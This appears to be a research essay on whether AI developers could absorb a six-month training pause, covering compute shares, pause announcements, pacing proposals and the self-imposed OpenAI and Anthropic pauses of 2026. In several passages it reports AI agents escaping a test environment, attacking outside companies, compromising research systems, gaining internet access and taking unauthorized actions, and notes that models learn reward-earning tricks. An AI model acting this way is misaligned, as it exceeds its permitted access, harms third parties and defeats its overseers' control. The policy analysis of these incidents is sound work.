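The run still started with many problems unsolved, which the team said was normal. New hardware fails most often early in its life. Progress was so slow at first that the status tracker showed about two years remaining. One fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps. The engineers traced it to a simple summing function in PyTorch, an open-source software library. Fixing it also resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

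Developers can't fix every fault in advance, because some appear only when the whole system works on one job. A paused developer therefore may not be able to make up time immediately with the chips it gained while waiting. If those chips are new, the first weeks of the delayed training run may go badly.

### Small runs, trial runs and data

Researchers judge a pretraining method by how well the model predicts text or code it has not seen. The usual measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the main test set in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent (e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40).

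OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, which corresponds to 47 percent. If differences this small matter so much, a forecast for a large run has to be quite precise.

Small runs can support forecasts like that as long as the method stays the same. New techniques are riskier, because an improvement that helps a small model may fade in a large one. The GPT-4.5 team was surprised at how differently the parts of its method scaled. To reduce this risk, OpenAI carried out what the team called "very large de-risking runs" before the final run. According to Timewell's summary of the discussion, these runs started from a configuration known to be stable and tested whether new techniques kept working as the scale grew. Epoch AI similarly says that developers scale up in steps because they want to know how well an algorithm scales before they launch a much larger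 run or build a much larger cluster around it.

The team said OpenAI had mainly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 it was also short of some kinds of data. A developer in that position gains less from chips that pile up during a pause and more from better data, or from methods that learn more from the same data. Some of this work is dull, such as Raschka's example of deciding how much code to put in the training mixture. Much of it needs only small experiments, which a ban on large runs would allow. Neither set of notes on the discussion gives a separate time for licensing or cleaning data, so it is unclear how much of the year that work took.

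### Building tasks for RL training

Latent Space's *State of Post-Training* (2025), a podcast interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, attributes recent progress in RL training to better data and more trustworthy rewards rather than better optimization methods.

If a model solves a task every time, or never, its attempts all earn the same reward, so comparing them teaches it little. Tasks therefore stop being useful for training as models improve, and developers must keep building harder ones. They also have to check the programs that grade the attempts, because a model will learn any trick that earns the reward.

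Staff can do most of this work by giving the tasks to existing models, without a large training run. A pause on training would therefore hardly slow it, and a developer might well finish a six-month pause with a better set of tasks than it would have had on the original date.

Since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, preparation has also included more security work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company held back its larger RL runs for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was about to release. OpenAI restarted the largest of these runs on August 28, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. It had paused the runs to do this preparation, so the pause could not have ended before the preparation was finished.

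### The times on record

The table gives the dates for five OpenAI models. "Spud" and "Bel" are code names.

| Model | Preparation before training | Training | End of training to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | ended by September 2022 | more than six months |
| GPT-4.5 | about a year | 90–165 days, probably May to September 2024 | about five months |
| Spud | not published | pretraining reportedly ended by late March 2026 | a strong model expected in "a few weeks" |
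| GPT-6 Astra | not published | length not published | release began September 3, 2026 |
| Bel | not published | pretraining reportedly ended by late August 2026 | unreleased at that point |

Only GPT-4.5 has a figure in every column. It took about 22 months from the start of the project to release, and the training run took four or five of those months. The months after the run probably included fine-tuning and certainly included the safety evaluations that OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions.

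The date for Spud comes from an internal memo by Altman, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. If his estimate of a few weeks was right, OpenAI had greatly shortened the time between pretraining and a usable model, though staff can use a model before it is released. The evidence for Bel is weaker because it comes from a leaker whose claims appear in *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026).

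### How much compute goes to final runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on serving its models. About $500 million of the research and development compute spending went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, generating data, basic research and unreleased models. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last months of the year.

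Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model and falls to about 12 percent without that model. The Chinese companies spent $141 million and $216 million, far less than OpenAI, so the low share for final runs doesn't seem to depend on size.

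A ban on final runs alone would therefore let most research continue. If OpenAI had moved the 9.6 percent of its research compute used for final runs to other research, that research would have had about 11 percent more compute. The gain would have been larger if the pause had come in the middle of a big run. At $2 an hour each, 70,000 H100s cost about $3.4 million a day, or a quarter of OpenAI's average daily research spending in 2024. A pause that interrupted GPT-4.5's training might have freed enough chips to increase compute for other research by a third, though Epoch AI gives a wide range for the size of the cluster.

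Denain and Wu point out that these figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. The figures also stop in 2025, before the largest RL runs.

Some direct evidence suggests that research continues when a large training run stops. In August 2026, while OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting, according to Fortune (2026). The hold doesn't explain all of the increase, because AI agents were making experiments easier to run anyway. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

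### When the rule catches trial runs

The 90 percent of OpenAI's research spending that did not go to final training runs included the very large trial runs for GPT-4.5 as well as small experiments. Nobody outside the company knows how much those trial runs cost. A rule that stops training above a certain size may also stop some trial runs of this kind.

The 2023 letter's threshold, which was GPT-4, shows how easily this could happen. OpenAI's convention was that each whole number in the GPT series meant about 100 times more compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 meant about ten times more. A trial run with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute would have been as large as GPT-4, and one with a thirtieth would have been well below the threshold.

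Suppose a developer plans a trial run in four months and the final run in nine, and everything after the trial depends on its results. A six-month pause that covers only the final run causes no delay. If the pause also covers the trial, the trial starts two months late, in month six, and the final run moves to month eleven. The remaining preparation time in the absorption formula should therefore be measured up to the first run that the pause forbids, which may come months before the run that produces the new model.

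Regulators could set the threshold higher, between the largest trial and the final run. A single threshold for the whole industry would be hard to set this way, because one developer's trial may be as large as another's final run. Regulators could instead exempt runs intended as trials. But a trial run produces a working model, and the developer could later decide to continue training it or release it.

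A voluntary pause can be vague about which training runs it covers, but a law can't. When OpenAI restarted its large RL run in August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### From one large project to overlapping runs

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. A company that works this way does one large run at a time, with long gaps between runs, which fits the absorption argument. Developers have since moved away from this way of working.

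The first change was RL training on existing models. OpenAI's measurements suggest that its pretrained models hardly got better at predicting code in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from this that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

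The measurements use a small test set, and the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. But compute estimates support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in compute.

These later stages used relatively little compute at first. For OpenAI's early reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute. A pause on individual runs above a certain size would have missed most of this training, and a developer could start the next such run as soon as its tasks and methods were ready.

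By 2026, RL runs had become large projects in their own right. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the company's reasoning model, describes long RL runs in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effort put in. If each doubling of compute brings the same gain, a run planned for ten doublings has nine tenths of its gain after using half its compute. A developer that had to pause there might finish the run six months late, but it would already have most of the improvement it hoped for.

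Pretraining has also picked up again, starting with GPT-5.3 according to thezvi's reading of the same measurements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Research lost to a pause in 2026 might therefore mostly affect models a year or two later.

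In 2026, OpenAI was working on several generations of models at once. It had finished pretraining Spud by late March. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the leak is right, it had by then pretrained Bel as the basis for models after GPT-6. OpenAI itself confirms that before the first version of Astra was released, it had large RL runs planned or under way for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November 17, when Willison (2026) compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Later that month, OpenAI's chart of its pretrained models included an unreleased successor.

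Individual projects may not have become shorter. Tokenfeed, a jokey news aggregator and not a strong source, describes GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, about as long as GPT-4.5 took. But a company with several projects in progress can spend two years preparing each model and still be only weeks from its next large run. The absorption argument depends on the time left until that next run. A developer that starts a large run at least every six months never has six months of preparation left, so a six-month pause will always delay at least one of its runs.

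The chance that every developer is between large training runs at once is even smaller. By Epoch AI's count, the leader on its Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This measures releases, and a company can retake the lead without a new pretraining run, but it suggests that developers' schedules are well spread out. If five developers each spent a quarter of their time on large runs, on unrelated dates, all five would be between runs about 24 percent of the time. If each spent half its time on them, that would fall to about 3 percent.

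More companies are getting close to the frontier. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

If RL runs count, some large run is probably always under way or about to start. The evidence for this is good for OpenAI in 2026 and weaker for other companies, although Anthropic had a pretraining run close enough to starting in November that holding it back made headlines. If only pretraining counts, the claim is less certain even for OpenAI, because the leaked dates allow for gaps of weeks or months between runs.

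Developers could still absorb a six-month pause for models they plan to pretrain a year or more from now, unless preparation became much faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's own account of 2026 gives automation only a minor role, but AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models.

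## What developers would do once a pause is announced

A developer with overlapping runs can't count on its ordinary schedule to absorb a pause, so it has a strong reason to change that schedule once a pause is announced. It could start a run early, move its chips and staff to permitted work, or use the wait to prepare a larger run. If the pause is voluntary, it could also keep training while its rivals stop.

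### Starting before the pause takes effect

Suppose a government announces a six-month pause three months before it takes effect and exempts runs already under way. A developer that is two months from ready starts in month two and loses nothing. More generally, let N be the months of notice and count R from the day of the announcement. A developer that can't start within the notice period is late by

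**N + P − R months, or not at all if that is negative,**

as long as its preparation continues at full speed. With N at three and P at six, the results are:

| Months from ready at the announcement (R) | Run starts in month | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The developer that is four months from ready has the most to gain from hurrying. If it skips a trial run to save a month, it can start in month three, just before the ban, instead of in month nine. Without a pause, the same shortcut would move the run up by only one month, which the developer might not consider worth the risk of a failed run. An announcement can therefore cause some large runs to start earlier and with less testing.

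In the invented industry with staggered three-month runs, a six-month pause without notice causes an average delay of three months. Exempting runs already under way halves that to a month and a half, because the quarter of developers in the middle of a run no longer have to stop. If everyone due to start in the first month of the pause also starts before it, the average falls to about one month.

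Without the exemption for runs already under way, the developer that was two months from ready would train for one month, stop for six, and finish six months late. A government can prevent a rush to start training by applying the pause to those runs too, but the pause then does more harm to any developer that happens to be training when it begins.

Developers can also do smaller jobs in advance, such as generating data before the pause to train on afterwards. AI Futures Project proposes a pause in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers, and it lists early data generation among the proposal's main weaknesses.

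No government has yet announced a binding pause on AI training, so the evidence that developers would rush to train models before one took effect comes from other fields. Chinese technology companies stocked up on Nvidia chips when they expected the United States to tighten its export controls. This supports the idea that developers would want to act before a pause, but buying chips early is much easier than finishing a training run early. Anyone with enough money can order more chips, and they remain useful for years. A developer can bring a run forward only if its data, design and cluster are almost ready.

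Economists call a similar possibility in climate policy the "green paradox". Owners of oil and coal who expect strict rules later may sell more before the rules arrive. They may never earn anything from fuel left in the ground, whereas a developer can still do its training run after a six-month pause ends. Developers therefore have less reason to hurry before a short pause than before a permanent restriction, unless a rival could use the six months to get ahead. Training clusters, like mines and wells, have limited capacity, so an announcement can bring forward only part of the activity.

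### Moving chips and staff to permitted work

A ban on large runs would not affect most research compute, but developers would have to find other work for the chips reserved for the banned runs. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, passes on the advice that developers should plan in advance which projects would use those chips. Developers that did so would lose less research time when a pause began.

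One estimate suggests this substitution could cancel almost the whole effect of a short pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models Anthropic's decision to put off a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. The estimated median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

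Amodei expects a larger effect. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. The two estimates may measure different things, since a company's next flagship model could be weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on time. Amodei also had a reason to present the delay as a real sacrifice. On the other hand, the AI Futures Model assumes one long training run, which leads it to underestimate the delay from a short interruption.

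Staff may instead move away from preparing the next run. When Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, it moved its pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work and about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who spend a pause on security aren't preparing the next model, so b, the share of preparation that the pause blocks, is well above zero. A company that stopped only because the law required it wouldn't have the same reason to reassign them, and its pause would probably cause a shorter delay.

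Alaga and Schuett conclude that a pause has to slow research as well as deployment to prevent an overhang in methods. Their own scheme is less strict. It clearly requires developers to stop publishing related research, but Alaga and Schuett are unsure whether developers should also stop conducting it.

### Preparing a larger run

A developer whose run is ready when the pause begins can use the extra chips and better methods to make the run either shorter or larger. In the earlier example with fourfold growth in compute and a threefold gain from methods, the developer shortened a four-month run to about 1.2 months after a six-month wait. It could instead keep the run at four months and train with about 3.5 times the effective compute it had planned. This would produce a better model than the shorter run but finish later, six months behind the original schedule.

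The larger run also needs more preparation. A trial run at a tenth of the final size would also have to grow 3.5-fold, and might then exceed the pause's limit. In that case, the developer couldn't test the new design until the pause ended, which would delay the final run further.

In June 2026, the blogger felipecalerof pointed out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that waiting also makes a training run a better investment. Cheaper computing and better methods raise the expected return, so investors may pay for a larger run than they would have before. By the same reasoning, a longer pause is more tempting to break, because whoever breaks it gets a bigger improvement.

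The longer a pause lasts, the more companies can afford to break it. At the rates Epoch AI estimates, improvements in hardware and training methods together halve the cost of training an equally capable model about every six months. If a run at the permitted limit costs $1 billion when the pause begins, matching it would cost about $500 million six months later and $250 million after a year. A pause of several years would therefore need to bind many more developers than a pause of six months.

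### Staying out while rivals comply

In the public argument over the employees' letter, Samuel Hammond wrote that American AI companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all stopped but each does better by continuing. A developer that cares about a possible disaster, as well as about its own business, should stop alone if

**(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (loss from a disaster) > (cost of stopping alone).**

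Developers can all want a pause and still all keep training. As an invented example, suppose a disaster would be 100 times as bad for a developer as stopping while its rivals continue. If stopping alone lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, the expected benefit is half the loss from stopping, so the developer keeps training. If every developer stopped and the chance fell by eight points, the expected benefit to each would be eight times that loss.

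The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is great enough to justify one company stopping alone, and that its stop would make it easier for others to follow. In the example, a 10 percent chance that everyone else follows is enough to make stopping worthwhile, because it raises the expected reduction from 0.5 to 1.25 points. Irving adds that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz doesn't agree yet, but in August 2026 he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks before.

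The longer a pause lasts, the more a company could lose by stopping. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that every week a company waits gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A company might therefore accept a pause of a few weeks before its rivals agree to one, but refuse a six-month pause on the same terms.

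If some developers stay out, the delay to the world's best model depends on how far behind they are. Suppose the leader stops completely for P months and its closest rival, L months behind, continues at the same pace. The rival reaches the leader's old level in month L. If the pause has ended by then, the leader is still ahead and the frontier is P months late. If it hasn't, the rival sets the frontier from then on, and the frontier is only L months late. The delay to the frontier is therefore

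**the smaller of P and L.**

Among American companies, L is probably a matter of weeks, since the leader on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks. A company that stopped alone for six months would fall six months behind its own schedule but barely delay the frontier.

### What developers have said about stopping

Three developers promised in writing to stop under certain conditions, and Senator Sanders quoted these promises in his August letter. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2025, Meta said it would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, and OpenAI said it would halt further development at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

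Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its safety commitments. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer that pauses alone both falls behind and leaves the work to less careful companies. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

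The companies sounded much more willing to slow down after the summer's security incidents. On September 12, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training without waiting for the others. Anthropic's revised policy no longer promised that the company would stop alone, but still allowed it to.

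Even with these endorsements, it is unclear whether developers would comply with a six-month ban. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", rather than separate decisions to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Neither has said how long it could withstand that disadvantage.

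Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also objects to pausing because authoritarian states might build AI first. Commenting on Amodei's essay, thezvi takes this as an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody.

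### Agreements to stop together

Alaga and Schuett propose that all frontier developers pause whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who makes developers stop | How a developer could avoid stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | the public, by criticizing those that continue | withhold test results or accept the criticism |
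| Pausing agreement | the other signatories, through contractual penalties | refuse to sign, or pay the penalty |
| Mutual auditor | one auditor that tests every member's models | refuse to give the auditor that power |
| Legal requirement | a regulator that can impose fines | lobby for weaker rules |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising, because developers might accept it and it would be harder to ignore than public pressure. In the longer run, they want a legal requirement. No one has tried any of the versions, and they say their case for the benefits is based mainly on what seems plausible in the abstract.

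A pause that begins when a model fails a test gives other developers little warning, so they have less opportunity to start runs early. Some developers would still have a reason to trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett worry that leading companies could do so dishonestly to hold back competitors, and that lagging companies could do the same to catch up. The developer with the most to gain is one that has just finished a run. If its next run is nine months away and a rival's is one month away, a six-month pause delays the rival's run by five months without delaying the developer's.

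An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett cite Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, and warn that US courts might not accept public benefit as a defense. They suggest that each company could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, or that an auditor could report a failed test to the other companies. Hammond suggests an industry body under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law and the power to enforce coordinated delays.

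### Rules that cover research as well as training

Most recent proposals also include limits on research, so that developers can't just move their chips from training to experiments. There is no agreement on how to set these limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed version if nobody develops a better one in time.

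*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) describes four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would stop training and experiments, although staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. To prevent companies from getting training data through their customers, the proposal would forbid them to train on customer data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI.

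A milder option would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to tell apart from other research, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for work that every competitor could use. The project still assumes that some safety research would make models more capable, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

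As an alternative to these minimums, companies could be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The last option is to limit the risk itself, for instance to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

In August, the project considered the risk limit the best of the four if governments could carry it out well. By late November, its blog had published arguments against a similar idea, requiring companies to convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval.

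The proposal by felipecalerof combines two caps and a tax. The first cap would limit the total compute a company could use for research and development each year. Below that cap, a tax would rise with the amount of compute used, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small developers. The second cap would limit individual training runs, so that a company couldn't put its whole allowance into one run. Companies with an approved safety plan could get a higher research cap.

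The post argues for this over a six-month ban on training, which it predicts would gain time now but none later, when models are closer to being dangerous and preparation is more useful. It also describes several weaknesses in its own proposal. Research consists of many scattered jobs, so it is harder to monitor than one large run, and a company might mislabel its research or divide it among related firms. A cap on each company would mainly restrict the leaders and let others catch up. The tax would also become less effective as companies became willing to pay more for computing.

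In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a way to monitor how companies use their compute. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it makes models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company cuts capability research and development from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and uses most of the difference to serve customers.

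A cut of that size would greatly weaken the absorption argument. In the AI Futures Model, ten times more compute produces about 2.5 times more research effort. If that is right, research would continue at roughly 62 percent of its old pace. If research is also what takes longest to prepare, a developer nine months from being ready to train would start a little over two months late after six months under the rule. A six-month ban on training alone would not delay it.

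Lifland, and Larsen and Dean, have estimated the capability delay from several restrictions:

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before new models may help with AI research | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
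| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year to rapid self-improvement by AI |

The comparison favors the lasting rules because they remain in force for years, while the first row is a single interruption. All the figures come from one group of forecasters, who call the waiting-period estimates highly uncertain and the cap estimate rough. But the differences are large enough to suggest that a rule's effect on research matters more than whether it stops a particular training run. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine it with a waiting period. The cap slows progress at once, while more of the waiting period's benefits come in the long term.

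### Congress and China

A law could bind every developer in the United States, but it would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

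Developers would find it harder to stay out of a legal pause than a voluntary one, but the debate over it would give them months of notice, and so more time to start training runs early. AI Futures Project believes the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, though it says some of its own proposals may need approval from Congress.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If China continued at the same pace, a six-month American pause would delay the world's frontier by the full six months, because Chinese models would still be about a month behind when it ended. ChinaTalk suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer, since American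 companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

Chinese developers would probably slow down as well, because part of their progress comes from following American companies. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation seems to close about half of that gap, though little evidence supports this share, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their models harder to copy.

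During an American pause, Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market, but would have no new ones to copy. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. By that estimate, a two-year American pause would delay frontier progress worldwide by about one year, after which Chinese developers would lead.

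## What the training pauses of 2026 show

No law has yet stopped a frontier training run, so the only pauses to study are the five that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026. That total counts the long hold on OpenAI's largest RL run separately from the two-week stop around the same time.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Dates | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models meant for release | smaller training runs, other research, customer products | two weeks, probably from about July 20 | August 18 |
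| OpenAI, largest RL run | a large run for future versions of Astra | smaller training runs and tests | until August 28 | August 18 |
| OpenAI, autumn | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | ChatGPT and paid access for other companies | September 20 to October 1 | September 25 |
| Anthropic, summer | higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | other RL training | several weeks, mostly in August | August 31 |
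| Anthropic, winter | pretraining of its next model | smaller-scale research | November to January at the earliest | October 26 |

### Where OpenAI's chips went

OpenAI paused training in the summer because it discovered on July 20 that its own agents had attacked outside companies and compromised its research systems. It shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. RL training used far less computing power while teams adapted their work to the new rules, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety.

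A second round of restrictions followed on August 7, when OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. From then on, Astra could run only in the most secure research environments. Many Astra jobs had to wait until staff moved them there, and a significant number were still waiting on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

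The July restrictions reduced total RL compute because they affected a service that RL work in general relied on. The August restrictions applied mainly to one family of models. In the week after they began, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work's share of the chips in the jobs OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of chips fell by only about 2 percent.

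This is the best direct measurement of how a developer uses chips that a restriction frees. In the absorption formula's terms, the restrictions probably blocked a large share of preparation in late July and a small share in mid-August.

The measurement covers one week and only RL work. Between July 20 and August 6, most of Astra's RL chips were running tests of the new security measures, so some of the work that stopped on August 7 was not research into better models. The number of chips in use is also a poor guide to progress, because an experiment on an older model may or may not teach researchers something they can apply to Astra's successor.

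### How much time OpenAI lost in the summer

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That sentence is about the security work as a whole, not the two-week stop, and it gives no dates. Axios reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had already told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

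OpenAI had some reason to emphasize the sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. The only outside estimate comes from experts who told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, roughly a day or less of the company's 2024 spending on research compute. If the sacrifice was large, it must have been mostly staff time and postponed research.

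Astra's release is firmer evidence of a delay. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to postpone the release, and on September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened its protections. The release began on September 3, just under four weeks after the August 7 warning. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not published an earlier date and would have needed some of that time for testing anyway.

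The delay to the largest RL run is even harder to determine because OpenAI described the run in two ways. On August 18, OpenAI called it the company's "largest planned frontier RL run", which suggests that training had not begun. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" the "previously paused" run, which suggests that some training took place before the pause. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had done a little of the training before July and still had most of it left to do.

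If OpenAI's run had not begun and still needed weeks of ordinary preparation, the hold may not have delayed it. If the run was under way, the hold delayed it by its full length. That was at least ten days, from August 18 to August 28, and at most 39 days, if the hold began on July 20. The public record is therefore consistent with any delay from zero to 39 days.

### Eleven days in the autumn

OpenAI paused training again after an agent in a training run gained limited internet access on September 20. NDTV's wire story *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2. This date is almost certainly an error, because The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began.

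Some early coverage also suggested a different cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause to incidents over the summer. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before announcing the pause, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

The autumn pause was shorter than the summer one but broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and also stopped running them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Agents depend on such tools, and by mid-August they were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by OpenAI's research staff. If the staff lost their best agents for eleven days, preparation for later runs also slowed, unless older models could do the work nearly as well.

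OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened, and planned to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its assigned task. It therefore lost the training done in the old run, which could have been a day's worth or a month's. The incident caused this loss more than the pause did, since OpenAI could have abandoned the run without stopping anything else. An outsider who sees only the release dates can't separate the delay caused by the incident from the delay caused by the pause.

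OpenAI permanently changed how it trains models after the pause. It built what it calls an offline world, a store of saved web content that lets models practice searching and using web applications without an internet connection. cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports that all of the company's frontier models now train this way. If models learn less from saved pages than from live ones, every later training run will be less effective.

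The public learned late that training had paused and that it had resumed. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, five days after it began, and disclosed on October 23 that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training was on hold for only six days of the four weeks between those announcements. A competitor that assumed the pause was still in force would have thought by October 23 that it had lasted 33 days, three times its true length.

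### The release OpenAI abandoned

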